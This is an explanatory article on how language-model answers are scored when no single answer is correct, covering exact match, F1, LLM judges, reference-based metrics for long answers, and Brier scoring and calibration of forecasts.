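# Evaluating language-model answers when no single answer is correct

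## How factual answers are scored, and which questions do not fit

Researchers commonly evaluate language models by asking them many questions and comparing each answer with a stored correct one. This works well for questions such as which city is the capital of Wisconsin. But people also ask models to predict how many drugs a regulator will approve next year, or to suggest how a company might shorten its application. Such questions may have no stored answer, or many good answers that hardly resemble one another. Alternatives include checking forecasts against events, reading the reasoning behind an answer, and rating answers for qualities such as relevance or originality.

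### Scores for factual answers

A benchmark is a set of tasks and a rule for scoring the answers. Researchers use it to estimate an ability they cannot observe directly. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of GSM8K, which uses grade-school word problems to measure multi-step mathematical reasoning and scores the answers by exact match.

Exact match compares the model's answer with a reference answer that the benchmark's makers wrote or approved in advance. The score is 1 if the two are identical and 0 otherwise. For example, if the reference answer is "Madison", the answer "The capital is Madison" scores 0. Sebastian Raschka, a machine-learning writer who gives this example, considers exact match suitable only where an answer has one standard form.

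Token F1 gives partial credit for shared words. (Tokens are the words, or pieces of words, into which a program splits a text.) Precision is the share of the answer's tokens that also occur in the reference answer, and recall is the share of the reference answer's tokens that occur in the answer. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If the reference answer is "Madison" and a model answers "The capital is Madison", one of the answer's four words matches, so precision is 0.25. The answer contains the whole reference, so recall is 1 and F1 is 0.4.

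Semantic answer matching compares the meaning of answers rather than their wording. A second language model receives the question, the reference answer and the free-form answer, and checks whether the two answers agree. It would accept "The capital is Madison". *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) reports that this method agreed almost perfectly with human graders on the question sets MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, about as closely as the graders agreed with one another. Models that graded without the reference answer agreed poorly with the humans.

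An LLM judge is a language model told to rate or compare the answers of other models. It may have a reference answer, as in semantic answer matching, or only a list of criteria, as when it rates an explanation of inflation from 1 to 10 for clarity. Model and human judges often compare two answers to the same question and pick the better one. A system's win rate is the share of these comparisons it wins. A system can reach a win rate of 60% against a poor rival. Raschka notes that such preferences are relative and do not prove that the winner is good enough to use.

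Some free-text answers can still be scored clearly. An evaluator can check whether a number falls within a permitted margin of error, or run tests on a program the model wrote. According to Raschka, scoring is difficult when several responses can be valid and quality has several dimensions. For instance, one summary of a report may omit the main limitation, another summary of the same report may exceed the requested length, and a third may be concise but get a number wrong.

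### Reliability and validity

Reliability is the degree to which a measurement gives the same result when repeated. Validity is the degree to which a score supports the conclusion drawn from it, which is usually broader than what the score measures. *Measurement to Meaning* (2025) distinguishes a criterion, which an evaluator can measure directly, such as accuracy on linear algebra textbook questions, from a construct, which is abstract, such as mathematical reasoning. A high score on the textbook questions is good evidence of how well a model answers such questions, but a claim that it has human-level mathematical reasoning needs more evidence.

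A score can be reliable and still invalid, and retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) provides a clear example. A RAG system searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to a question, then gives them to a language model along with the question. The model can then answer from recent or private material, such as a company's files, that was not in its training data.

Wang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *PIKE-RAG*, a paper from Microsoft Research Asia, compared several such systems on 500 questions from HotpotQA, a benchmark that mostly requires combining two facts from Wikipedia. One question was which country is home to Alsa Mall and Spencer Plaza, with the reference answer "India". GraphRAG, a system that turns documents into a network of linked entities, placed both in Chennai, India, and appended a string of references to its own records. The answer is right, and its exact-match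 score is 0. The same thing happened across the whole sample (all figures are percentages):

| System | Exact match | Token F1 | Judged accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain RAG | 56.80 | 72.67 | 82.60 |
| GraphRAG, local mode | 0.00 | 10.66 | 89.00 |
| PIKE-RAG | 61.20 | 76.26 | 87.60 |

Judged accuracy is the share of answers that GPT-4 marked correct when given the question and the reference answer. Wang and colleagues checked a sample of these verdicts by hand and found that all of them matched human verdicts.

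Exact match gives the same GraphRAG answers a score of zero every time, so the score is perfectly reliable, but whether it is valid depends on what someone wants to conclude from it. GraphRAG found the right answer to most of the 500 questions and had the highest judged accuracy of any system, so the zero does not show that it never found the right answer. The zero does support the narrower conclusion that GraphRAG does not give short answers on request. When Wang and colleagues tried to refine its prompt, it kept repeating the question and citing its records.

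Agreement between graders is a common check on reliability, and it has the same limit. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) describes a test in which six models answered the same questions twice, once by choosing among five options and once in their own words. Three graders were unanimous on 805 of 850 items (94.7%), and the models ranked in the same order in both formats. This is good support for the ranking, but the paper treats the absolute accuracy figures as upper bounds on accuracy in ordinary open-ended conversation, where users don't supply answer options.

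Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 articles that introduced language-model benchmarks at leading conferences up to 2024. Almost all the articles had a weakness in how they defined the ability being tested, chose tasks, scored answers, or drew claims from the results. Only 53.4% presented evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to measure. Exact match was the most common scoring method. 81.3% of the articles used it at least in part, while 17.1% used LLM judges.

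That review covers what benchmark makers wrote. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) instead analyzed the scores of 53 models on 56 benchmarks. They reasoned that two benchmarks measuring the same ability should rank the models in much the same order, and that a benchmark for a different ability should rank them differently. BBQ, a benchmark for social bias, failed this test because its accuracy rankings resembled those of reasoning benchmarks more than those of other bias benchmarks. One BBQ item says that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The correct answer is that the passage doesn't say. A model may pick John because it is biased or because it reasons badly.

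The scoring method mattered as well. Among benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal (declining harmful requests), a shared format predicted similar rankings better than a shared ability did. When Desai and colleagues divided the benchmarks only by whether they used an LLM judge, a shared ability no longer predicted more similar rankings. They caution that two sound benchmarks could disagree because a concept such as bias may have several independent parts. Still, replacing exact match with an LLM judge, an obvious choice for open-ended questions, may change what a benchmark measures. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, with which the US standards agency NIST sought comments on a draft guide until March 31, 2026, describes consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluation as "only beginning to emerge".

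### Four types of question

Wang and colleagues designed PIKE-RAG for industries with large stores of specialised documents, where much of what people want to know is not written down in any one place. They sort questions into four types by how the answer relates to the documents and how much reasoning is needed to get from the documents to the answer. Experts in pharmaceutical applications wrote the examples about biosimilars, which are close copies of biological medicines already on the market, using data that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes.

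Factual questions ask for something that the documents state outright. "Is Abrilada an interchangeable biosimilar product?" is one: a system that finds the right sentence has the answer. (An interchangeable product is one that a pharmacist may substitute for the original.)

The answer to a linkable-reasoning question is only implicit in the documents, so the system must gather several pieces of information and combine them. Wang and colleagues distinguish four kinds. Bridging questions require moving from one entity to the next, such as finding the biosimilars of the arthritis drug Humira and then looking up each one's licence application number. Quantitative questions require counting or other statistics, comparative questions require comparing two things, and summarizing questions require condensing many passages into one account.

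The answers to predictive questions are not stated in the documents. To estimate how many biosimilars the FDA would approve in 2024, a system has to retrieve the approval date of every earlier product, count the approvals in each year, and extend the trend. Wang and colleagues add that such a question may have more than one correct answer, because prediction is uncertain.

Creative questions ask for a plan or a new idea. In the example, a company has a new biosimilar of Humira and wants to prepare its licence application in as little time as possible. A system would retrieve the application papers of earlier biosimilars, work out how long each stage took and what lengthened or shortened it, and propose a course of action. The answer is meant to give experts ideas rather than a plan to carry out as it stands.

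A question's type depends partly on what the available documents contain. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with three similar questions. "How many biosimilar products have been approved by the FDA?" is factual, because the documents include a table that lists them all. The same question about interchangeable biosimilars is a linkable-reasoning question, because no single source gives the total and the system must pick out the right products and count them. The question about approvals in 2024 is predictive. Adding a page that states the number of interchangeable products would make the second question factual, and adding the FDA's full list for 2024 would make the third a counting question. The paper appeared in January 2025, so the 2024 total already existed and was missing only from the documents.

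Predictive and creative questions lack a reference answer for different reasons. Several forecasts of next year's approvals may be reasonable today, but only one number will turn out to be right at the end of the year. With a creative question, such as how to prepare an application, no later event will show that only one answer was correct. *PIKE-RAG*, Microsoft Research's own article about the system, gives two medical examples that differ in much the same way: predicting the disease a patient most likely has, and suggesting reasonable treatment plans. A later test may settle the diagnosis, but the patient's recovery under one plan doesn't show how the others would have worked.

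Wang and colleagues consider exact match, F1, precision, recall and judged accuracy primarily suited to factual and linkable-reasoning questions, which have definite answers. For predictive and creative questions, they write, "the utility of these metrics diminishes", because the answers are uncertain or subjective and no single one is correct. They consider trend judgement and qualitative analysis more appropriate for predictive questions. Trend judgement scores a prediction by whether it got the direction of change right, and qualitative analysis involves reading an answer's reasoning and describing its strengths and faults. For creative questions, they propose assessing relevance, diversity, comprehensiveness, uniqueness and inspiration together. In this passage, they do not define these criteria or specify who should apply them or on what scale.

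Wang and colleagues did not test their proposal for predictive and creative questions either. Every benchmark in their experiments comes with reference answers. Three of them, HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue, are based on Wikipedia and consist of questions that require combining facts from several passages. The other two are legal: six tasks from LawBench, on Chinese law, and Open Australian Legal QA, whose 2,124 questions and answers GPT-4 wrote from Australian legal texts. Two of the LawBench tasks have "prediction" in their names, but the model must supply an existing provision of the law that fits a given case, and the benchmark stores the right one. Even the legal consultation task, which is the closest to open advice, scores each reply against a stored answer from a consulting website. Microsoft Research's article likewise reports only accuracy and F1 on the three Wikipedia-based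 benchmarks, and says that the quality of responses in its treatment-plan example is difficult to evaluate.

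## Why matching a reference answer stops measuring quality

The claim that a question has no single correct answer, on which Wang and colleagues rest their advice, can mean at least five things:

- Many answers are correct. Yotkova, Kastreva and colleagues (2026), in *How Correct Is Your Answer?*, give the example "Name three cities in Europe". "Paris, Rome, Vienna" and "Oslo, Athens, Porto" are both fully correct and have no word in common. "Paris, Rome, Cairo" is wrong.
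- The answer is not settled yet. In October nobody knows how many biosimilars the FDA will have approved by the end of the year. Any total below the number it has already approved is wrong.
- The answer never will be settled. Nobody can rerun last year to find out how many drugs the FDA would have approved with twice as many reviewers. A number larger than the number of applications it had is still wrong.
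- Answers are better or worse, but none is right. Proposals for speeding up drug approval differ in cost, effect and risk to patients, and no proposal is the correct one. A proposal that relies on a repealed law still fails.
- Quality depends on who reads the answer. A good explanation of vaccines for a ten-year-old is a poor one for a nurse. The claim that vaccines kill bacteria in the way antibiotics do is false for both.

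In all five cases some answers are wrong, so an evaluator still has something to measure. The possible replacement for a single reference answer depends on the case. A program can check that each city is in Europe. For the approvals, the outcome will later provide a reference (see "Scoring forecasts against what happened"). No simple rule or future event can settle the other three kinds of question.

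### The argument against matching

The case against reference matching has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A matching score measures how far an answer agrees with a reference answer.
2. Agreement with the reference measures quality only if the reference covers every good answer.
3. For questions with no single correct answer, the reference cannot cover every good answer.
4. So for these questions a matching score does not measure quality.

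Suppose the question is how a regulator could speed up drug approval, and the reference answer is "hire more reviewers". The answer "recruit additional examiners" means the same thing but shares no words with the reference, so its token F1 is 0. The answer "hire fewer reviewers" means the opposite, but two of its three words match, so precision and recall are both 2/3 and F1 is 0.67.

Semantic answer matching can fix both errors by accepting the first answer and rejecting the second. But suppose a third model answers "share inspection results with foreign regulators". This is a reasonable proposal because it could spare regulators from inspecting the same factories twice. Its F1 score is 0, and a semantic matcher also rejects it, correctly, because it does not mean the same thing as "hire more reviewers". A better matcher would still give this answer no credit, because the reference includes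 only one of the reasonable proposals.

*Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* states the problem formally. Each question Q has a set A_Q of correct answers, and the grader has to decide whether a response R belongs to that set. A matcher checks only whether R is equivalent to one stored correct answer, a. The two decisions are guaranteed to agree only if every correct answer is a paraphrase of a. The definition also assumes that someone can determine whether any response is correct. That holds for the European cities question but not for the drug-approval question, where proposals range from excellent to useless with no clear boundary. Even with a complete list of acceptable proposals, a matcher would give the best and the barely acceptable the same score.

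The second premise is the easiest to dispute, because an evaluator who only wants to rank systems may not need every score to be right. If an incomplete reference lowers every system's score by about the same amount, the ranking stays the same. But systems may differ in which good answers they tend to give. If one usually proposes more staff and another usually proposes changes to procedure, the reference "hire more reviewers" favors the first for reasons unrelated to quality.

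Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026), in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, show that such errors can change a decision even with factual questions. Exact match rejected 48 of 115 answers that human annotators judged correct, and accepted none of the 26 that they judged wrong. Feng and colleagues also asked the models how likely each answer was to be correct, and used the exact-match scores to choose a formula for adjusting these confidences. Per 100 answers, a system that answers only when its confidence reaches 80% would withhold 57.4 more correct answers with the chosen formulas than with the unadjusted confidences, but only 7.8 more wrong ones. In a repeat with new questions, the overall disadvantage was much smaller, and its confidence interval included zero.

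In the same figures, the answers that matched were correct. *DAFE* (Badshah and Sajjad, 2025) likewise found that exact match was strict, but that the answers it accepted were usually correct. A match with a good reference is therefore evidence that an answer is good, but a failure to match is only weak evidence that it is bad when other good answers exist.

### Evidence from long answers

Researchers met this problem before current chatbots existed, when they began building systems that write paragraph-length answers. The standard test was ELI5, a collection of questions and answers from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five", where people ask things like how jellyfish function without brains. The standard score was ROUGE-L, which measures the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order, allowing gaps, relative to the lengths of the texts. ELI5 has about 12 human answers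 per question, and a system's score comes from the one its answer matches best.

Krishna, Roy and Iyyer (2021), in *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering*, built a system that came first on the public leaderboard, and then tested whether the score meant anything. They scored two texts that could not possibly be good answers: the question itself, repeated five times, and a human answer to a randomly chosen different question. They also scored the longest human answer to each question against the other human answers. The results on a scale of 0 to 100 were:

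| Text | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|
| Answers from an early RAG system | 16.1 |
| Human answer to a random other question | 16.2 |
| Answers from a second retrieval system, BART + DPR | 18.5 |
| The question, repeated five times | 20.0 |
| Longest human answer to the question | 21.2 |
| Answers from Krishna and colleagues' system | 24.4 |

An answer that just repeated the question scored higher than two real systems, and the leading system scored higher than the human answers. Krishna and colleagues then showed people the question with their system's answer and the longest human answer, in random order. People preferred the human answer in 68% of comparisons and the system's in 14%, and called the rest a tie.

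The human answers may score lower on ROUGE-L than they otherwise would because Reddit users can read earlier replies before they write, and may deliberately add something different. But good answers to an open question also differ from one another, since a second useful reply to "What causes traffic?" would often name another cause. The people who compared the answers were mostly computer science graduate students, who told the researchers that they often could not judge whether a technical answer was correct. Their preference for human answers is therefore better evidence that those answers stayed on topic than that they were accurate.

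Xu, Song and colleagues (2023), in *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*, addressed that weakness by hiring experts in seven fields, including biology, law and history. The experts compared pairs of answers, spent 15 to 30 minutes on each question, and wrote a paragraph to justify each choice. Xu and colleagues then checked how often automatic scores matched the expert's preference. ROUGE did so for 58% of pairs. BERTScore and BLEURT, which use language models to compare meaning as well as wording, did so for 57% and 62%. Picking the longer answer matched the expert's preference for 68%. The comparison gives the length rule a slight advantage because it includes the history questions, where the human answers were especially long and the experts usually preferred them. The reference-based scores could not be computed for those questions, which had only one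 human answer each. Even so, the best reference-based result, 62%, is not far above the 50% expected by chance, and pairs of experts agreed with each other about 80% of the time.

If reference-based scores do poorly because the questions are open, they should do better on closed questions. Xian, Fan and colleagues (2025) provide a way to check this in *An Empirical Study of Evaluating Long-form Question Answering*. They collected answers from seven language models and had people rate 2,079 of them for correctness and informativeness. Some questions came from WikiEval, a set of factual questions about Wikipedia pages, and others from ANTIQUE, a set of open questions that users had asked on Yahoo! Answers, many of them requests for reasons, instructions or personal experience.

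Xian and colleagues measured agreement with the human ratings separately for each of the seven models, using Spearman correlation. This is 1 if two scores put the answers in the same order, 0 if the orders are unrelated, and −1 if one order reverses the other. The correlation for ROUGE-L ranged from 0.44 to 0.75 on the factual questions, but only from −0.14 to 0.29 on the open questions. A GPT-4 judge with detailed criteria did much better than ROUGE-L on the open questions for every model, with correlations from 0.55 to 0.84, but did worse than ROUGE-L on the factual questions for every model.

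The argument predicts this pattern, which also shows that length alone doesn't make word overlap useless. The human raters saw a reference answer next to each model answer, which should have made their ratings follow the reference more closely, yet ROUGE-L still failed to track those ratings on the open questions. However, the two collections differ in more than openness, and answers from a public forum may be worse references than answers drawn from Wikipedia.

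### When experts write the references

Medical questions allow a stricter test, because doctors can write the references. For *MORQA*, Yim, Ben Abacha and colleagues (2025) assembled patients' questions in English and Chinese, many with photographs of a wound or skin condition. In one, a patient reports that a deep cut from a fall is still swollen after a month and a half, and the doctor suspects an infection and recommends urgent care for antibiotics. Most of the questions with photographs have two or more answers by medical professionals. Yim and colleagues also collected 16,041 expert judgements of answers from several AI systems, on qualities such as accuracy, completeness, relevance and writing style.

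They first compared automatic scores with the experts' overall ratings of the English answers, averaging three kinds of correlation for each score. The average was only 0.15 to 0.20 for ROUGE-L, depending on the collection. It was 0.34 to 0.43 for grades from three large language models that were shown the doctors' reference answers, which is better but still modest agreement.

In their second experiment, Yim and colleagues scored doctors' answers as if an AI system had written them. Each wound-care question has three doctors' answers. They took out one and scored it against the other two, and they scored GPT-4o's answer against all three. BLEU, like ROUGE, counts shared words and phrases.

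| Score (0 to 1) | Doctor, English | GPT-4o, English | Doctor, Chinese | GPT-4o, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.047 | 0.062 | 0.111 | 0.123 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.435 | 0.450 | 0.225 | 0.496 |
| BERTScore | 0.663 | 0.664 | 0.690 | 0.692 |
| GPT-4o as judge | 0.552 | 0.615 | 0.660 | 0.783 |
| Human experts | 0.975 | 0.863 | 0.975 | 0.661 |

GPT-4o matched or beat the doctors on all four automatic scores, but the human experts rated the doctors higher. The doctors accepted nearly all of one another's answers, so the low automatic scores came from the many acceptable ways to advise on the same wound, not from medical disagreement.

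Some of GPT-4o's advantage may come from the study design, since its answers had three references to match while the doctors' answers had two, and in one row GPT-4o graded its own answers. Those differences do not explain why acceptable answers by doctors scored so low in absolute terms. A competent doctor gets a ROUGE-L of about 0.435 on these questions, so a score that low does not mean an answer is bad.

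The wider study's Chinese results need more caution. On two of the three Chinese collections, BERTScore tracked the human ratings about as well as the large language models did, or better. But the expert who rated those answers was told to judge whether they were consistent with the references. A reference-based score can do well on that task without measuring how good the advice is.

### Adding more references

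The evaluator can respond by storing more reference answers. If two good answers are missing from the list, adding them solves the problem raised by the argument's second premise.

Listing every correct answer works when there are few of them, but the list quickly becomes too long when answers can be combined. If a question asks for any three European cities, a list of 500 cities yields more than 20 million correct sets. An evaluator can easily check each city instead of storing every set, and the same is true of some technical tasks. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* gives the example of a request for any network that contains a loop. Testing a network for a loop is easy, while deciding whether it is the same as a reference network can be very hard when both are large. In such cases the evaluator should check the required property directly, without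 a reference. However, no comparable test exists for whether a proposal about drug approval is good.

Adding more reference answers doesn't always help. ROUGE-L remained a poor measure on ELI5 even with 12 or so answers per question. In *MORQA*, Yim and colleagues gave model graders zero, one, two or three doctors' answers and measured how well the grades correlated with experts' ratings. On wound care, GPT-4o's average correlation rose with each added reference, from 0.24 with none to 0.32 with one, 0.35 with two and 0.38 with three. On dermatology, it rose from 0.18 with none to 0.42 with one, then fell to 0.39 with two and 0.38 with three. Gemini 1.5 Pro also did slightly worse with three dermatology references than with one.

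Yim and colleagues suggest that the dermatology references may have varied too much, and they describe wound care as the less variable field. If they are right, extra references help most when good answers resemble one another, so they help least with the open questions that need them. Two fields are too few to establish this.

### Using a language model as the matcher

Using a language model instead of word overlap to compare answers with the reference solves the first problem in the drug-approval example. Badshah and Sajjad built DAFE, in which two language models compare each answer with the reference and a third decides when they disagree. They measured agreement with human graders using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. On short factual questions, DAFE scored between 0.68 and 0.99, depending on the question set and the model that answered.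 A lenient form of exact match, which only required the reference to appear somewhere in the answer, scored between 0.28 and 0.61.

*Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* found near-perfect agreement between answer matching and humans on questions that human annotators had judged to have a unique correct answer. Removing the other questions cut the collection by more than half, even though the whole collection came from multiple-choice exams. The paper states that its results do not apply to questions with several correct answers unless the reference list contains as many of the distinct answers as possible.

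Yotkova and colleagues gave three language models about 1,000 exam-style questions without answer options, and human annotators sorted the answers into eight classes. One class, "alternative-correct", is for answers that are right but differ in meaning from the reference. It contained nearly a quarter of the answers from GPT-4o and from Qwen3-8B, and a tenth of those from Gemini 2.0 Flash. Other classes are for answers that are incomplete, add a false claim to a correct answer, or contradict the reference or the question.

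They then applied their own semantic matcher, CAP. It turns the reference and the model's answer into full statements, and a language model estimates whether each statement implies the other, contradicts it, or does neither. Answers that paraphrased the reference scored 71 to 80 out of 100 on average. Alternative-correct answers scored 27 to 32, close to the 23 to 39 for answers classed as invalid. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, alternative-correct answers scored lower than invalid ones.

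CAP's formula gives full credit for implication, none for contradiction, and 30% for neither. "Oslo is a city in Europe" neither implies nor contradicts "Paris is a city in Europe", so even an ideal matcher would give it 30%. Systems that answer questions about data with charts have a similar problem, since several charts may answer the same question. *Lexara-RF* (2026) compares scores that use a reference with scores that do not. Of the cases where the two disagreed, 44% were valid alternatives and 24% were true measurement errors.

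A large language model might recognize that Oslo is also a correct answer, but it would then be judging from its own knowledge, with the reference as only one piece of evidence. The section "Ratings by people and by models" covers how well models judge without a reference. When a model is given a reference, it is hard to predict whether it will rely on that or on its own knowledge. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) describes a test in which models marked students' work against a deliberately false solution. They still ranked better work above worse fairly well, but they gave some correct answers almost no marks because these differed from the false solution. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) reports the opposite failure. When researchers replaced the reference answers with ones that conflicted with what the judges had learned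 in training, the judges often failed to apply the references as instructed.

### Checking the facts inside an open answer

A more promising objection is that open-ended answers contain parts that are either right or wrong. A proposal to share inspection results makes claims about what inspectors do, what the law allows and how long inspections take. An evaluator can check these claims without deciding whether the proposal is the best one. Similarly, an evaluator can check whether a forecast cites last year's number of approvals correctly before anyone knows next year's.

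The study by Xian and colleagues provides some evidence that matching short facts can track quality better than matching whole texts. Its third collection, ASQA, contains ambiguous factual questions, each with several short correct answers that a good long answer should include. The study used exact match to look for these short answers inside the long one. For six of the seven models, the exact-match scores followed human ratings better than ROUGE-L, which compares the whole text.

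The facts need not come from the reference answer either. Feng and colleagues examined 26 factual answers that were wrong according to a benchmark's references but correct according to their own annotators. Language models that graded these answers using only the references gave them an average score of about 0.3 out of 1. Models that also received facts retrieved from Wikipedia gave them between 0.65 and 0.78. Feng and colleagues retrieved the facts using only the question, so that a persuasive wrong answer could not influence which evidence the grader saw.

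Accuracy also matters to the people who judge open answers. In a sample of 50 written justifications that Xu and colleagues examined, the experts mentioned factual accuracy 36 times, more than any other quality. A good answer has to get the essential facts right, because a false central claim, such as the wrong treatment for an infected wound, can make the whole answer useless or dangerous.

Accuracy alone does not make an answer good. "Drug reviewers examine evidence from clinical trials" is true, but it doesn't help someone who asks how to speed up drug approval. Xu and colleagues tested QAFactEval, a program that checks an answer against a set of source documents. It picked the answer that people had judged more factual in 69% of pairs, but the one they preferred overall in only 50% to 54%, about as often as chance. The experts in the study cited ease of understanding as the deciding reason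 more often than accuracy, and some preferred an answer because it covered more of the question. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) reports a comparable gap for newer systems that write long, sourced answers. Scores for citation quality agreed with experts' overall preferences in 42% to 47% of comparisons, and in 54% to 59% of those where the experts agreed with one another.

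## Scoring forecasts against what happened

When a question is about the future, an evaluator can wait and use the actual outcome as the reference answer. Suppose a model says in October that there is a 70% chance that the FDA will approve more biosimilars this year than last year. In January, the evaluator can check the FDA's list of approvals. A single outcome can refute only a forecast of 0% or 100%, so it cannot show whether 70% was a better estimate than 55% or 95%. Even if the number of approvals did not rise, the model was not necessarily wrong, because it gave that outcome a 30% chance.

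A longer record gives more evidence of how accurate a forecaster is. If a model gave each of a thousand events a 70% chance and only 400 of them happened, its probabilities were too high. A long record can also show which of two forecasters tends to be closer to the truth.

Each question needs a resolution rule fixed beforehand. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) gives the example of whether the first estimate of British economic growth for the second quarter of 2026 will exceed 0.6%, the figure first published for the previous quarter. The rule names the official release that decides the answer. Otherwise, people could argue later about whether a revised figure counts.

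### The Brier score

The Brier score of a forecast is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome:

Brier score = (p − y)²

Here p is the forecast probability, and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Evaluators average the score over many events, and lower is better. Brier introduced the score in weather forecasting in 1950, according to *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026).

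Suppose that seven of ten events happen, and that three forecasters each give the same probability to all ten:

| Forecast for every event | Score for each event that happens | Score for each that doesn't | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 |

The forecast that matches the frequency does best, and this is true in general. If someone believes that an event has probability p but reports r, the score they should expect is

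p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = (r − p)² + p(1 − p)

The term p(1 − p) does not depend on the report, and (r − p)² is zero only when r = p. A forecaster therefore gets the best expected score by reporting what they believe, which makes the Brier score a proper scoring rule. Even a forecaster who knows the true probability has an expected score of p(1 − p), which is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 for events with a 70% chance.

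Some simpler scores are not proper. If the error is not squared, someone who believes an event is 70% likely would expect an error of 0.42 if they reported 70%, but only 0.30 if they reported 100%. Accuracy counts a forecast as right if it falls on the correct side of 50%, so it gives 51% and 99% the same credit. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, advise against using accuracy as the main measure for yes-or-no questions because it does not encourage honest probabilities. Scores based only on the direction of a change have a similar weakness (see "Trend judgement").

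A proper score favors honest forecasts on average, but luck matters in a small sample. Suppose independent events each have a 70% chance of happening, and one forecaster says 70% while another says 50%. The first forecaster has a 30% chance of scoring worse after one event, 15% after ten, and about 1% after a hundred. Detecting a smaller difference in skill takes more events.

If a question has several possible answers, such as the winner of an election with five candidates, the evaluator adds up the squared differences for all of them. *Forecast-Dojo* (2026) gives a score of 1 − 1/K for spreading the probability evenly over K answers, which is 0.8 for five candidates. On a yes-or-no question, an even split scores 0.5 under this version instead of the usual 0.25, because the same error is counted once for "yes" and once for "no". Some benchmarks instead report the Brier Index, which is 100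 × (1 − √average Brier score). Higher scores are better on this index, where always saying 50% scores 50 and a perfect forecaster scores 100.

### Calibration

A forecaster is well calibrated if the stated probabilities match the frequencies, so that about 70% of the events given 70% happen. The forecaster who gave 70% to all ten events above was perfectly calibrated, but did not know which were more likely. The table compares that forecaster with two others, who both split the events into the same likely and unlikely groups of five. All five events in the likely group happened, and two in the unlikely group did.

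| Forecasts | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 70% for all ten | 0 | 0.21 |
| 100% for the likely five, 40% for the others | 0 | 0.12 |
| 90% for the likely five, 50% for the others | 0.10 | 0.13 |

The calibration error is the average gap, across groups, between the stated probability and how often the events happened. The forecaster who said 90% and 50% was off by ten points in both groups, but still scored better than the perfectly calibrated forecaster who said 70% every time. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) cites a classical analysis that splits the Brier score into the uncertainty of the events, the forecaster's ability to separate likely events from unlikely ones, and calibration. For the forecasts of 90% and 50%, uncertainty contributes 0.21, separating the events subtracts 0.09, and poor calibration adds 0.01.

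A good Brier score does not guarantee good calibration, as Wang, Wang and Deng point out, and some decisions depend on the probability itself. For example, a merchant might insure a cargo whenever the risk of loss exceeds 45%. If the forecast is 50% but the true risk is 40%, the merchant would buy insurance that the true risk doesn't justify.

Good calibration does not guarantee useful forecasts. Paleka and colleagues imagine 100 cardinals, one of whom will become pope. A forecaster who gives each of them a 1% chance is perfectly calibrated. A second forecaster gives 10% to each of five favorites, including the eventual winner, and 0.5% to each of the rest. The second forecaster is less well calibrated, because one in five of the favorites wins rather than one in ten, but the forecast is clearly more useful. It also has the better Brier score, 0.0085 compared with 0.0099, where lower is better.

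Crowds of people can be well calibrated overall but poorly calibrated on the subjects that matter most. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports an analysis of about a million questions on four forecasting platforms. The forecasts generally matched how often events happened, but they were systematically biased on some highly consequential subjects.

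### Forecasts in free text

In all these examples, the question names the possible outcomes and the forecaster only supplies probabilities. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) have the model come up with the answer too. They used language models to turn about 248,000 news articles into a training set of forecasting questions called OpenForesight. One question is who will become the new prime minister of Ukraine by July 17, 2025, and the answer is Yulia Svyrydenko.

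The model names one answer and gives a probability, q, that it is right. Chandak and colleagues check the answer by semantic answer matching, so "Geoffrey Hinton" matches "Geoffrey Everest Hinton". The score, for which higher is better, is:

- 1 − (1 − q)² if the answer is right
- −q² if the answer is wrong

An answer given with 40% confidence scores 0.64 if it is right and −0.16 if it is wrong. An answer given with 0% confidence always scores 0.

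Suppose the named answer really has a probability p of being right. The expected score is then

p[1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p)q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)²

The expected score is highest when q = p, so the model does best to state the probability it actually assigns to the answer it names. The expected score is then p², which increases with p, so the model also does best to name the answer it rates most probable. If it gives one candidate a 40% chance and another 30%, naming the first has an expected score of 0.16, and naming the second has 0.09. The expected score is negative if q is more than twice p. Naming the 40% candidate with 90% confidence has an expected score of −0.09, which is worse than the 0 for naming any candidate with 0% confidence.

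With an expected score of p², a model also has little to gain by guessing on hard questions. A guess with a 5% chance of being right has an expected score of only 0.0025. When Chandak and colleagues trained a model with this score as its only reward, it answered "Unknown" about 40% of the time, with a confidence near zero. They then added one point for every right answer. This makes the expected reward p + 2pq − q², which is still highest when the stated confidence q equals p, the chance of being right, but the 5% guess now has an expected reward of 0.0525. The model trained this way answered "Unknown" only about 4% of the time.

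The score ignores the probabilities a model would give to answers it does not name. Chandak and colleagues derived it from the Brier score for several answers by assuming that the model gives all other answers a probability of zero. They acknowledge that this is technically incorrect and that the model should ideally report all its guesses. For example, two models that both give Svyrydenko 40% get the same score even if one puts the remaining 60% on a single rival and the other spreads it over ten people. The score also ignores the explanation, so a 40% forecast based on which parties would vote for her scores the same as one based on her name being familiar (see "Qualitative analysis of a forecast's reasoning").

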